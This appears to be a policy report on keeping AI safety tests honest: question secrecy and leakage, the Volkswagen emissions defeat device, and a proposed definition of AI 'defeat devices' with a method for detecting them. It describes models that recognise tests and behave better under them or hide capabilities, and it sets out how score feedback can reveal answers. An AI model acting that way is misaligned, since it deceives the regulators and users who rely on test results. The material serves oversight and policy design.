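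Bova et al. recommend paying auditors by default and withholding payment when evidence shows that they missed something they should have found. The government would have to discover those misses, so it would need to keep some testing expertise of its own. Gujarat's bonus also depended on accuracy, which was measured by repeat visits, so an auditor could earn it at a clean plant or a dirty one. The incentives had weaker effects when Bova et al. modeled about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real market than the 50 in their main version.

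### Questions the developer has not seen

The usual way to stop a developer from training on the test questions is to keep them secret. A regulator might write 5,000 questions, publish a description and a few samples, and draw 500 at random for each test.

Another defence is to keep replacing the test questions. LiveBench, a general benchmark launched in 2024, takes questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles, so that older models cannot have seen them in training. A safety test could similarly draw on newly reported attacks.

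Secret questions can leak during a test. When a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, therefore keeps two hidden sets of questions. It uses a "semi-private" set for commercial models accessible only through their developers' servers, and saves the fully private set for programs that run without internet access. A developer may also have access to the questions because it paid for them. OpenAI commissioned most of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to them, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, when it announced a record score in December 2024.

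Scores can also reveal a test's answers. Suppose a model has to label the same 500 records safe or unsafe each time it is tested, and the regulator returns an exact score. A developer that had the records but not the answers could change one label at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and know every answer after 501 submissions. Limiting each developer to a few submissions a year and rounding the scores would make this impractical.

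How quickly a question set leaks therefore depends on how the regulator uses it, and one test on a developer's servers can be enough to leak it. The cautious policy is to retire every question after one use. Testing 20 models a year with 500 questions each would then require 10,000 new questions annually. At an assumed $1,000 per question, they would cost $10 million, or 5% of what the developer with $20 billion in revenue could save each year by moving down one tier of the reserve. Long tests of AI agents would be far more expensive to replace, because each may need a simulated company with its own files, staff and software.

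New questions also make scores harder to compare. In the earlier example of a sliding fee, each point on a 100-point test was worth $10 million, so a set that was three points harder would cost a developer $30 million. Even if the sets were equally hard, a model that behaves well on 85% of all possible questions would typically score about 1.6 points too high or too low on a random sample of 500. The regulator could run an older, openly available model on the old and new sets and adjust scores for the difference. But if that model's training data included the old questions, the new ones would look harder than they are, and every developer would receive an undeserved bonus.

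*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) lists several ways for benchmark makers to check whether test questions have leaked into training data, including searching the data for paraphrased questions and hiding a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test files. If a model can complete the string, it has probably seen the files. Canaries catch accidental leaks better than cheating, since a developer that wanted to train on the test could delete the string first.

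Keeping the questions secret doesn't hide what kind of test the regulator will use. If a developer knows that the regulator will tempt its agents to exceed their permissions, it can train them on 50,000 temptations of its own. If the model learns only to recognise temptations written by testers, new questions from the same testers may not reveal the problem.

### What on-road tests found at Volkswagen

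Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Software in the engine's computer checked for signs of a laboratory, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car ran through a standard pattern of speeds. When it detected a test, it changed the engine settings to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. On the road, the engine went back to its usual settings.

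Road tests led to the discovery of Volkswagen's cheating, which repeated laboratory tests would have missed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly five to 35 times the legal limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then it had sold such cars for about seven years.

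The EU was already preparing road tests. Since September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with instruments attached. Traffic, weather and driving style make these measurements less exact, so the rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times. Manufacturers can still design for the conditions that count as a valid drive, but those conditions cover much more of normal driving than the laboratory test did.

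The EU went further on fuel use and required fuel meters in new cars from 2021. Petrol and diesel cars registered that year used about 20% more fuel than their official ratings. Researchers had found a gap of about 40% some years earlier. A more realistic laboratory test, introduced in 2017, probably explains much of the improvement.

The closest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with a random sample of its real work. This has drawbacks that a drive on the road doesn't. Somebody has to read private conversations, or trust another model to do so. Customers also differ, so a model that serves lawyers may behave better than an identical one that serves hackers. The comparison comes after release, when a rare disaster may already have happened, and it can't cover a model that people download and run on their own computers.

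### Defeat devices in AI

American law calls software like Volkswagen's a "defeat device". Ferrara argues that AI models can contain defeat devices too and proposes a definition with three conditions.

- A discriminator. Some property of the input is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
- A concealed swap. The model behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the model nor its operator declares this.
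- A gap. The change makes the model do better, on the test's stated criterion, under test than in use.

In symbols, the last condition is

*E*<sub>test</sub>[*φ*] − *E*<sub>use</sub>[*φ*] ≥ Δ > 0

where *φ* is the stated criterion, *E* its average and Δ the size of the gap. The favourable result can be a low score, so a model that hides its hacking skills on a capability test can also meet the definition.

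The definition's main strength is that an investigator doesn't have to prove intent. It covers both a device that an engineer installed and one that arose in training without anyone intending it. Of the 30 published cases that Ferrara classifies, 19 are of the second kind. The definition also exempts a safety filter that openly refuses a request, because nothing is concealed.

But a model can meet the formal conditions without detecting tests. Suppose a regulator tests only in English, and a model refuses dangerous requests more reliably in English than in Swahili. Language separates tests from use, the model's behaviour depends on it, nobody has declared the difference, and the test score comes out too high. The model has a real fault, and the regulator has a bad test. Ferrara excludes ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs on the grounds that no property of the input triggers them, but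 in practice some property usually does.

Concealment is also hard to judge. Ferrara counts Llama 4 as a defeat device because Meta sent a special version to the leaderboard, but Meta had mentioned this in small print. A regulator would have to decide how prominent a disclosure must be and how large a gap to tolerate between the tested model and the released one.

Ferrara would look for these devices by keeping the task the same and changing one kind of clue at a time. The five kinds are the wording, technical signals such as the server address, who the user appears to be, resemblance to known tests, and signs of monitoring. A model with a defeat device should react strongly to one kind of clue and little to the others. An outsider could run these comparisons without access to the model's internals. Nobody has yet validated the method, and Ferrara acknowledges that it would miss a model that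 relied on a sixth kind of clue.

### How likely detection has to be

Finding a defeat device deters the next one only if the developer loses more than it gained. If gaming saves an amount *S*, the regulator detects it with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*, gaming pays when

*S* > *q* × *F*

For the developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. The US federal draft sets a maximum of $1 million per day for breaking the transparency rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The table shows how likely detection must be to deter gaming.

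| What gaming achieves | Yearly saving | Fine of $600 million | Fine of $365 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point off the reserve | $20 million | 3% | 5% |
| Lower tier, with the output floor | $110 million | 18% | 30% |
| Lower tier, no floor | $200 million | 33% | 55% |

Under the state laws, a $3 million fine would not deter a developer that could save $110 million by gaming the test, even if it were certain to be fined.

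These figures assume a single year, no loss of reputation and a fine at the legal maximum. A fine of half the EU maximum would double the required chance of detection, to 67% for the largest saving. With the maximum fine, the required chance would fall to 20% if damage to the developer's reputation also cost it $400 million in business.

Late detection weakens the deterrent. A developer that games the test for three years saves $600 million, so even if it were certain to be caught at the end, the fine would only take back what it had saved. The regulator could demand repayment of the savings on top of the fine. In the one-year case, this would lower the required chance of detection from 33% to 25%, or from 18% to about 15% with the floor.

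Whether a developer games the test also depends on its alternatives. Suppose gaming costs $10 million, and the $150 million safety programme from the earlier example would also earn the lower tier. Without a floor, the programme leaves the developer $50 million better off, so it prefers the programme to gaming if the chance of detection is above about 23%. With a floor, the programme loses $40 million, so although a 17% chance of detection is enough to stop the gaming, the developer does nothing instead of running the programme.

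If every repeat exposed any gaming, repeating a fifth of all tests, as in Gujarat, would deter gaming for the $110 million saving but not for the $200 million one. There are so few large developers that a regulator could check each one every year. Recognising gaming and proving it would be harder. If a yearly check has a 60% chance of finding a gap between a model's behaviour in testing and in use, and the regulator can prove a breach in half of those cases, the chance of a fine is 30%, slightly too low to deter gaming for the largest saving.

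Gaming the test must also be illegal. Submitting the best of ten versions breaks no rule unless the law requires developers to disclose the other nine. Defeat devices that nobody installed are even harder to penalize, and Ferrara leaves open who should be liable for them. If the law punished only the gaps between test and real-world behavior that a developer knew about, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Fining developers for any large gap, but exempting those that find and report their own, would encourage them to check.
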